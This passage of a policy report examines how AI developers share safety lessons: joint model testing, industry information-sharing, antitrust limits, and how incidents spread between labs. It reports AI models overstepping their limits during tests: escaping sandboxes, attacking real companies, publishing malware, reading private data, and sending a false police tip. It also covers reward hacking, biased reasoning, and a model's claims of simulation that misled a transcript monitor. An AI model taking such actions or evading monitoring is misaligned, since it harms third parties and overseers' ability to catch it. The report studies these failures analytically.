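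| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios (Anthropic) | High scores in about 4% of o3's transcripts, under 1% of Sonnet 4's | A Claude model decided which refusals were needless |
| Protecting a secret password (OpenAI) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% | A test that three models pass perfectly can't separate them |
| Jailbreaks: 60 questions, each in about 20 versions (OpenAI) | Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from grading errors |
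| Factual questions without web access (OpenAI) | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | The models normally have web access for such questions |
| Scheming in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times (OpenAI) | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had designed the scenarios to catch one of its own models |

Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. Small choices in test design could matter a lot, as in one OpenAI test where the model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, however the student asked. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that the Claude models did not have. OpenAI left it out to make the comparison fairer, but this made the test less realistic for its own models. With the message included, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98.

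#### What the companies learned

OpenAI said that Anthropic's results mostly confirmed its existing research priorities, including sycophancy and misuse. It also valued some of Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, where a model that discovers wrongdoing might report it to outsiders. Anthropic said OpenAI's work had revealed limitations in its own models. It reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but did not attribute either to the exercise.

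Both companies also found faults in their own tests. OpenAI's automatic grader tended to count a tactful redirection as a failure to refuse, and it made this mistake more often with the Claude models. Anthropic had built its testing software around Claude and described tools to the models in plain text, which confused OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. A developer that tests only its own models could easily miss such faults, because its staff build the tests with those models in mind, and it would be hard to learn about them from a rival's system card.

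The companies learned much less about each other's safety practices other than testing. A cross-evaluation shows how a rival's model behaves and how the rival tests models, but not who at the rival can stop a release or whether anyone checks that staff follow the safety framework.

#### Was it repeated?

The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise in the following year. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic still hoped such testing would become a "regular practice". But Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of their work, because it took a lot of organising and meant using unfamiliar models. They thought publishing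 test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, citing The Information, reports that each company would get API access and promise not to retain the other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete.

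The promise not to retain data would address disputes like the one that followed the first exercise, but it could also make the tests less reliable. OpenAI found its grading errors by reviewing many transcripts by hand. If the promise covers transcripts, testers would have to review them before deleting them, and could not rescore old conversations after improving a grader.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

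The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about risks, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
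- Threats are attempts to steal, manipulate or gain unauthorised access to a model, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, planning for incidents and writing internal safety policies. If OpenAI reports that a model has become much better at finding software flaws, Anthropic can use the warning to improve its tests but not to improve Claude's coding. Nobody has explained how a member would find out that a rival had broken this rule,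 and a breach would be hard to prove because the same engineers may need the information for both purposes.

How much the members have shared is also unclear. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* noted that details of how the agreement had been used were lacking. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but it gives no example that an outsider could check.

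In the best-documented case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained their models on the answers of American ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Developers call this adversarial distillation, and their terms of service prohibit it. There is a safety reason to stop it, because a copied model could lack the original's safeguards. But the three companies would also want to stop it to protect their revenue, so we can infer little from this case about whether they would share information that only helped a rival.

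A more basic difference is that INPO's reviewers go into a plant and look for problems, whereas the Forum's members decide what to report. A company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others without much embarrassment. But the Forum's three categories have no obvious place for a company's own management failures, such as releasing a model before finishing its tests, and a rival could learn most about safety practice from these failures.

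### A proposal for sharing near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover more of these failures. Members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Reviewers would then examine everything that could have contributed, including the model, its safeguards, its monitoring and its operators. SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and advice based on their findings.

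Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and less visible. If an AI agent tries to get past a restriction and fails, its developer has no damage to explain and little reason to publish anything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that such cases would be the most valuable to share. He also pointed out that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws don't fit them well, because there may be no patch for an agent's bad behavior.

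SAFE was still a draft in August, when its backers invited others to help write the rules. They want it to emphasise learning over blame and to prevent any single vendor from controlling its conclusions. This would make it more independent than the Forum, whose members are the companies with something to report. However, the draft principles would not oblige developers to submit reports, and the exchange would teach very little if few did.

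### How an evaluator can carry lessons between developers

An evaluator that works with several developers can pass lessons between them even if they never speak to each other. METR is probably in the best position to do this. Besides its embedded team at Anthropic and its project on OpenAI's training, it investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

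METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. METR has eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from well outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to tell the investigators confidential information.

The agreement proved useful before the investigation had properly begun. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

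Suppose METR's researchers wanted OpenAI to benefit from this. Anthropic has published the story, so they could point to it. If it were still confidential, they could ask OpenAI how it knows that its own searches cover every transcript, without mentioning Anthropic. They could also add the question to the list they use for every developer. An evaluator can pass on a lesson this way, through a better question or test, without revealing the confidential details.

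This method has limits. The restrictions on what METR's embedded team can see and pass on protect Anthropic's secrets, but they also reduce what METR's researchers can learn from one another. METR would also struggle to keep a company anonymous. If it told OpenAI about a problem at "another developer", OpenAI could probably guess which one, whereas a problem INPO describes at an unnamed plant could have happened at any of dozens. And METR can't carry lessons to or from companies that don't give it access.

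A regulator that inspected every developer could avoid the last problem. Until one does, evaluators such as METR, who have notes from several companies, may be the closest thing the AI industry has to INPO's reviewers. Unlike INPO's reviewers, though, METR's staff do not come from the industry's operating teams or go back to a rival company after a visit.

### What competition law allows

Competitors that share information risk breaking competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices, but they usually judge an exchange of information by its purpose and likely effects. The legal risk therefore depends largely on what the companies share.

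The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. It doesn't settle whether AI companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

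Applied to AI safety, these principles suggest roughly the following:

| What rivals share or agree | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak and how to block it | Low | It closely resembles the threat information covered by the 2014 statement |
| Safety test methods, or results for released models | Fairly low | The information is technical, provided each company decides for itself what to do with it |
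| What an unreleased model can do | Higher | It may reveal a rival's progress and plans |
| When to release a model | High | Release dates are part of how the companies compete |
| A joint slowdown in development | Highest | A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is the most delicate because a warning that a model can now help make a weapon may also reveal to competitors how far ahead its developer is. Restricting how recipients use the information and keeping the details from staff who plan products both reduce this risk.

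American companies have had less general guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew federal guidelines that had described some arrangements as safe. Federal agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one as of aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Department of Justice to state in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a statement, like any agency guidance, gives less protection than an exemption written into law.

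Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. It exempts arrangements that bring improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges about future prices or output as especially serious. Sharing technical safety information is much less likely to cause legal problems, but the guidelines have no chapter on AI safety, and companies normally have to assess for themselves whether their arrangements comply.

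The same guidelines cover information that rivals pass through a third party, so a company can't make an unlawful exchange lawful by sending it through a trade body like the Forum or an evaluator like METR. An evaluator can probably share one developer's better test with another safely, but it would run a legal risk if it told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to release its next model.

### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

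In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

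American antitrust officials have mostly taken Lehane's side. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since this could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

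The companies' own conduct also suggests that the law allows plenty of cooperation. Without needing an exemption, they tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, and six of them have shared jailbreaks through the Forum.

Most of the companies in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index released their models without publishing the results of risk tests, which is a simpler reason to doubt that antitrust law explains most of the silence. A developer doesn't need an agreement with anyone to publish its own safety results, and the law seldom prevents it from doing so. If the law were the main obstacle, developers would presumably publish freely and hesitate only over private exchanges.

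Antitrust law is a much better explanation for the absence of a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down raises significant issues under the Sherman Act, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue such an agreement. People who describe antitrust as the obstacle to "safety cooperation" often fail to distinguish a joint slowdown from sharing a jailbreak, although the legal risks are very different.

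Legal uncertainty can discourage sharing that the law allows. Lawyers may advise against an exchange that would probably survive in court, particularly since private parties can sue as well as the government. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and experts to define what members could share and to set up legal protections. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, legislators added it to the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would reassure lawyers without giving companies a reason to share.

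Companies often have no reason to share, because the company that shares bears the cost and its rivals get much of the benefit. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes this argument about preparing for AI emergencies, and it applies equally to near misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a near miss costs a company $1 million in staff time, legal advice and embarrassment, and saves each of its five rivals $500,000, or $2.5 million in total. If all six companies report one near miss each, every company gains $1.5 million. But a company that stays silent while the other five report gains $2.5 million, so each company does best by learning from the others' reports without making its own.

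INPO addresses this problem with inspections, since a plant can't easily keep its near misses secret while reviewers from other companies are on site. Mengesha instead proposes that developers tell a public authority in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies, so that the authority can look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The authority could keep the plans confidential and reward good ones with lighter regulation or access to public computing. Mengesha still expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors.

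Fear of liability is another obstacle. The Forum says that companies will share less if they expect a report to lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. It recommends that sharing information in confidence not by itself trigger a duty to report to the government. This would encourage candour, but it could also let companies discuss a serious failure among themselves without the regulator knowing. That would be a more serious problem than the one Public Citizen raised about INPO, because the NRC at least had the reports.

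OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed setting up an industry standards body. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they could not rely on the US government to lead this effort, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Smaller developers are wary, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Open membership and independent governors could address some of that criticism. But the body would still lack the regulator's backing that INPO had at Peach Bottom, where years of criticism from other operators achieved little until the regulator closed the plant.

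## What do developers learn from a rival's accident?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started checking its own records two days later and soon found three incidents it hadn't known about. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor to act, although developers have little reason to share news of their accidents. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its first explanation of what had gone wrong lasted only about six weeks.

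### How one disclosure led to a search

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

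All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and did so in four separate runs.
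- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote that the company's account gave no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

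That criticism seems fair, although anyone was unlikely to find the incidents by chance, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Staff who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

The transcripts were also hard to judge. Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity because the exercise requires it. Ordinary monitoring software flags most of what the model is supposed to do. The real attacks usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

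OpenAI's disclosure made the search easier by giving Anthropic a specific question. Reviewers could check logs of simulated attacks for cases where a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, rather than for anything that looked wrong.

### What the search missed

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set that staff later found while preparing material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it got into another organisation's system and read one person's private information.

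Anthropic's wider scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how well the scan would detect an unfamiliar kind of accident. Anthropic also tested one of its existing monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Any developer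 that uses AI to read its transcripts could have the same weakness, and could check for it by running the same comparison on its own monitors.

The search was also limited because Anthropic looked for accidents that resembled OpenAI's. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a different kind of accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A search for leaks from sealed environments would not have found this.

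Anthropic later extended its review to tests in which models were deliberately given internet access. According to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), it had found nothing as severe as the hacking incidents, so it started looking for milder cases. It disclosed several in October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. A developer can use a rival's accident to decide where to start looking, but Anthropic found these cases only after it began searching for other kinds of incidents.

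### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. A competitor that acted only on the July account would have drawn at least three doubtful lessons:

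| What Anthropic said in July | What it found by September |
|---|---|
| The models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation | Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions |
| The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real | When Anthropic re-ran that model from the same point, it backed off only about 5% of the time |
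| Clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet | A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier |

The re-runs use a method called resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes edit what the model has seen, and let it continue. In one experiment, they returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package and added evidence that it was on the real internet. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without the new evidence.

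The model stopped taking that route only when Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs.

Anthropic named biased reasoning and recklessness as faults. It defines the first as interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and the second as continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. It still thinks properly sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents. But sealing the environment addresses only one of the causes, and the British institute's case involved no misconfiguration.

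Irregular drew a different conclusion, writing in August that the attack on the company with the matching name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. Even if most had the ability, their willingness to use it varied a great deal. When Anthropic placed several of its models at the point where Opus 4.7 had found the company, Opus 4.7 held back on the next turn about 17% of the time and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 82%.

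The September explanation also warrants some caution. Mythos 5's answers about its own beliefs changed with the wording of the question, Anthropic used other AI models to grade most of the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. METR's independent investigation could change the explanation again. METR's November report did not cover the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

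The July account gave other developers enough reason to search their records, but it was a poor guide to what they should fix. Delaying it six weeks to make it more accurate would have left them unaware of the problem for longer. A company that learns from a rival's first accident report should probably treat the explanation as provisional and check for a later one.

#### A training decision that Anthropic regrets

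The most useful disclosure for a competitor may be about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation. Staff found that version much more usable and worried that the tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic released it.

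Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Developers rarely admit that they made a safer version of a model but released another because people preferred using it. A rival that faces the same choice now has some evidence of the downside. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause, so copying these tasks might not be enough to prevent a similar accident.

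### How Anthropic turned accidents into tests

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built three kinds of test based on accidents at Anthropic and other organisations, and made them a standard part of its pre-release checks. In each test, an AI auditor creates the simulated environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

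| Test | Source | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking exercise that cannot be solved within its stated scope | Anthropic's incidents and the one reported by the British institute | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding tasks that a model can finish only by probing or leaving its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in | The same behaviour, outside cybersecurity | 59% | 15% | 0% |
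| A simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, tried to leave its sandbox, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic ran the hacking exercise 150 times. Severe harm in that exercise included faking an identity, planting malware, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

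Anthropic warns against reading these rates as forecasts. An auditor that tries to provoke harm will probably find more of it than an ordinary test would, and nobody knows how often models in normal use meet an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Even with better grading, the exercise therefore can't show what a model would do if it believed that the systems and people were real.

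The drop from 82% to about 30% overstates the progress, because two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21% and 22% on the same exercise. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and the newest models did worse than Sonnet 5, which had the best score at 12%. The incidents also explain little of the improvement. Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning until it investigated them, and it thinks the decline came from training changes it had made for other reasons.

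The test based on OpenAI's accident is the clearest case of Anthropic using a rival's experience. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure a model's willingness to carry out the attack rather than its ability. None of its released models carried out the attack. Anthropic then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

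This result suggests that flawed training tasks could make such an attack more likely, a more general lesson than a warning about one vulnerability. But the result comes from a simplified copy of the accident and a different company's model, so it can't establish why OpenAI's models behaved as they did.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and it had already released Petri, a simpler version of its auditing software. A competitor could use both to build the same kind of test for its own models, and would learn more from doing so than from copying a sentence in a safety framework.

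### The contractor that several developers shared

The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Meta and Google also said their models had hacked other organisations. The evidence suggests that the two companies learned of these incidents at least partly through Irregular, and not necessarily by following Anthropic's advice to search their records.

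Irregular tests models for several leading developers. For one test, engineers invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address. Models from different developers then made the same mistake. After working with one customer on the problem, Irregular switched off the faulty test, reviewed its logs and found that the same scenario had affected "a few" of its customers. Irregular says that all later public disclosures about its tests refer to this same problem, which Anthropic disclosed first.

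The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the site's earlier description of the summer's cases as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review, which led to Irregular's, and Irregular's review therefore probably led to Meta's disclosure. Irregular does not name its customers, though, and Meta may also have searched on its own. The origin of Google's disclosure is less clear. It may have come from the same faulty test, but the public accounts do not establish what made Google look.

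Because the developers shared a contractor, their reports of similar accidents may not be separate evidence that their models have the same fault. If one badly named company caused the accidents, they are closer to a single accident that happened to several of the contractor's customers. They do show that models from more than one developer would attack a real company under those conditions.

A shared contractor can spread a mistake to every developer that hires it, but it can also help them all discover it. Irregular, the contractor here, could see all its customers' runs, while each customer could see only its own, and one investigation was enough to alert the others. Developers that use the same outside tester therefore have good reason to require it to tell all its customers when one of them finds a fault. Irregular says the industry needs clearer ways to coordinate and share such information,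 with rules agreed in advance for handing over transcripts.

Irregular also drew lessons that other testers could adopt. It plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, because Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access when the contractor had left access on. It also wants to recheck invented names before every run, because someone can register a matching web address after the test is built. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. According to Reuters, Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity tests for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August.

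### Do organisations learn from other organisations' failures?

Studies of older industries suggest that developers can learn from a rival's accident. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined how the chance of a failed orbital launch between 1957 and 2004 changed as the launching organisation and others built up successes and failures. Organisations benefited from other organisations' failures as well as their own. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

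One likely reason is that people have no reason to investigate a success. Until 23 July, Anthropic treated its 141,006 runs as ordinary tests and learned nothing about the fault in a few of them.

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied when organisations pay attention to others, using accidents at the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with the level it could be expected to aim for, given past performance. Railroads close to that level learned mainly from their own experience. Those further above or below it benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railroads.

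Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits this finding. As far as it knew in July, it had had no such accidents, so it didn't turn to other companies' experience because of a poor record. It searched for them anyway, perhaps because OpenAI's accident was so serious and so similar to one it could have had. After Anthropic found its own incidents, its safety record was clearly far from what it wanted, and it then built tests from other organisations' accidents as well as its own. One company's conduct over two months can't confirm or refute a pattern found across an industry over 26 years.

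Some of the conditions that helped rocket and railroad companies also hold in AI. Developers build similar models and put them through similar exercises, sometimes with the same contractor, so one company's accident is often relevant to another. They also run enormous numbers of tests, so they have plenty of records to search once they know what to look for.

The most important condition missing in AI is that accidents get noticed. A failed launch is obvious, and American railroads have to report to the government any train accident above a certain cost. But an AI agent can attack a company without the developer, the contractor or the company noticing. The sample of known AI accidents is therefore incomplete in the way Denrell warns about, even for the developers that had the accidents.

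Researchers also knew how many launches had taken place and how far trains had travelled, so they could calculate accident rates. Anthropic published the number of runs it searched, and Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Without comparable figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has more accidents than Anthropic or simply runs more tests. Models also change much faster than railways. By September, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5 with its successor, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may be out of date before a rival can use it.

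Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search in July, and the search found accidents that would probably have stayed hidden otherwise. Nobody has shown that accidents became rarer as a result. Even Madsen and Desai, who could compare failure rates over almost five decades, could not easily separate the effect of learning from that of other improvements over the same period.

A few months without an accident would prove little, because accidents were already rare. Suppose a developer had them at the rate Anthropic found in July, six in 141,006 runs, and changed nothing. Its next 20,000 runs would still have a 43% chance of containing no accidents. That chance would fall to 5% only over about 70,000 runs, or more if accidents tend to cluster in the same test, as four of Anthropic's six did. The number of reported accidents would probably also rise for a time, because companies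 were searching harder.

### Is there a common way to report accidents?

OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete too. The attack on Hugging Face led it to review its agents' activity more widely, but outsiders still found activity it had not made public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that the agents had used ten more websites to communicate.

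On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing AI misalignment incidents and described six new ones. Under the framework, researchers report misaligned behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI intends to tell the public even before it has finished investigating or fixed the problem, and it hopes other developers will do the same. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company acknowledged that the industry had no shared standard and said it would work with competitors, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Until those criteria exist, each developer decides which of its own incidents to report.

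Anthropic also promised in September to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. But if every developer writes its own criteria, a rival can't tell whether a company that reports fewer accidents is safer or has set a higher bar for reporting. That makes it harder for developers to learn from each other, since they would want to copy the company with the better record.

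In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed. The task force asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would also let companies share information with each other confidentially. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot in which countries would start by agreeing on categories of incident and what information to share. He cited aviation, where airlines study near misses as well as crashes.

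None of this is a common standard yet, and existing reporting rules have missed serious cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the attack on Hugging Face met the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Better thresholds would not help when a company is unaware of its own incidents, as Anthropic was before 23 July. The Next Web observes that a duty to report begins only when a company knows that something has happened. Such a duty would not have revealed Anthropic's incidents in the spring, because nobody there had yet thought to look for them.

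## What do regulators take from one another?

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and within a year six other jurisdictions had a comparable body. Frontier AI laws came later, and those in California, New York and Illinois share definitions, thresholds and duties, many of which began as company practice. But rules can spread for several reasons, only one of which requires anyone to have checked that they work.

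### Four ways a policy spreads

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- In learning, officials judge that a policy has succeeded elsewhere and adopt it for that reason.
- In economic competition, officials adopt or avoid a policy because of what they could gain or lose to their neighbours.
- In imitation, officials copy a government they want to resemble, without much regard for what the policy does. Gilardi and Wasserfallen call this emulation.
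- In coercion, a more powerful government pushes others into a policy or prevents them from having it.

These are hard to tell apart, because they can all lead a city to pass a law soon after its neighbour does. Shipan and Volden tried to separate them by studying antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For each city and year, they recorded whether it passed its first law restricting smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. They then used a different measure for each mechanism:

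| Mechanism | What they measured | Effect on a city's odds of passing the law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The share of the state's population already covered by such local laws | 49% higher for every ten extra percentage points |
| Competition | The population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law, divided by the city's own population | 33% lower when this ratio rose by about nine |
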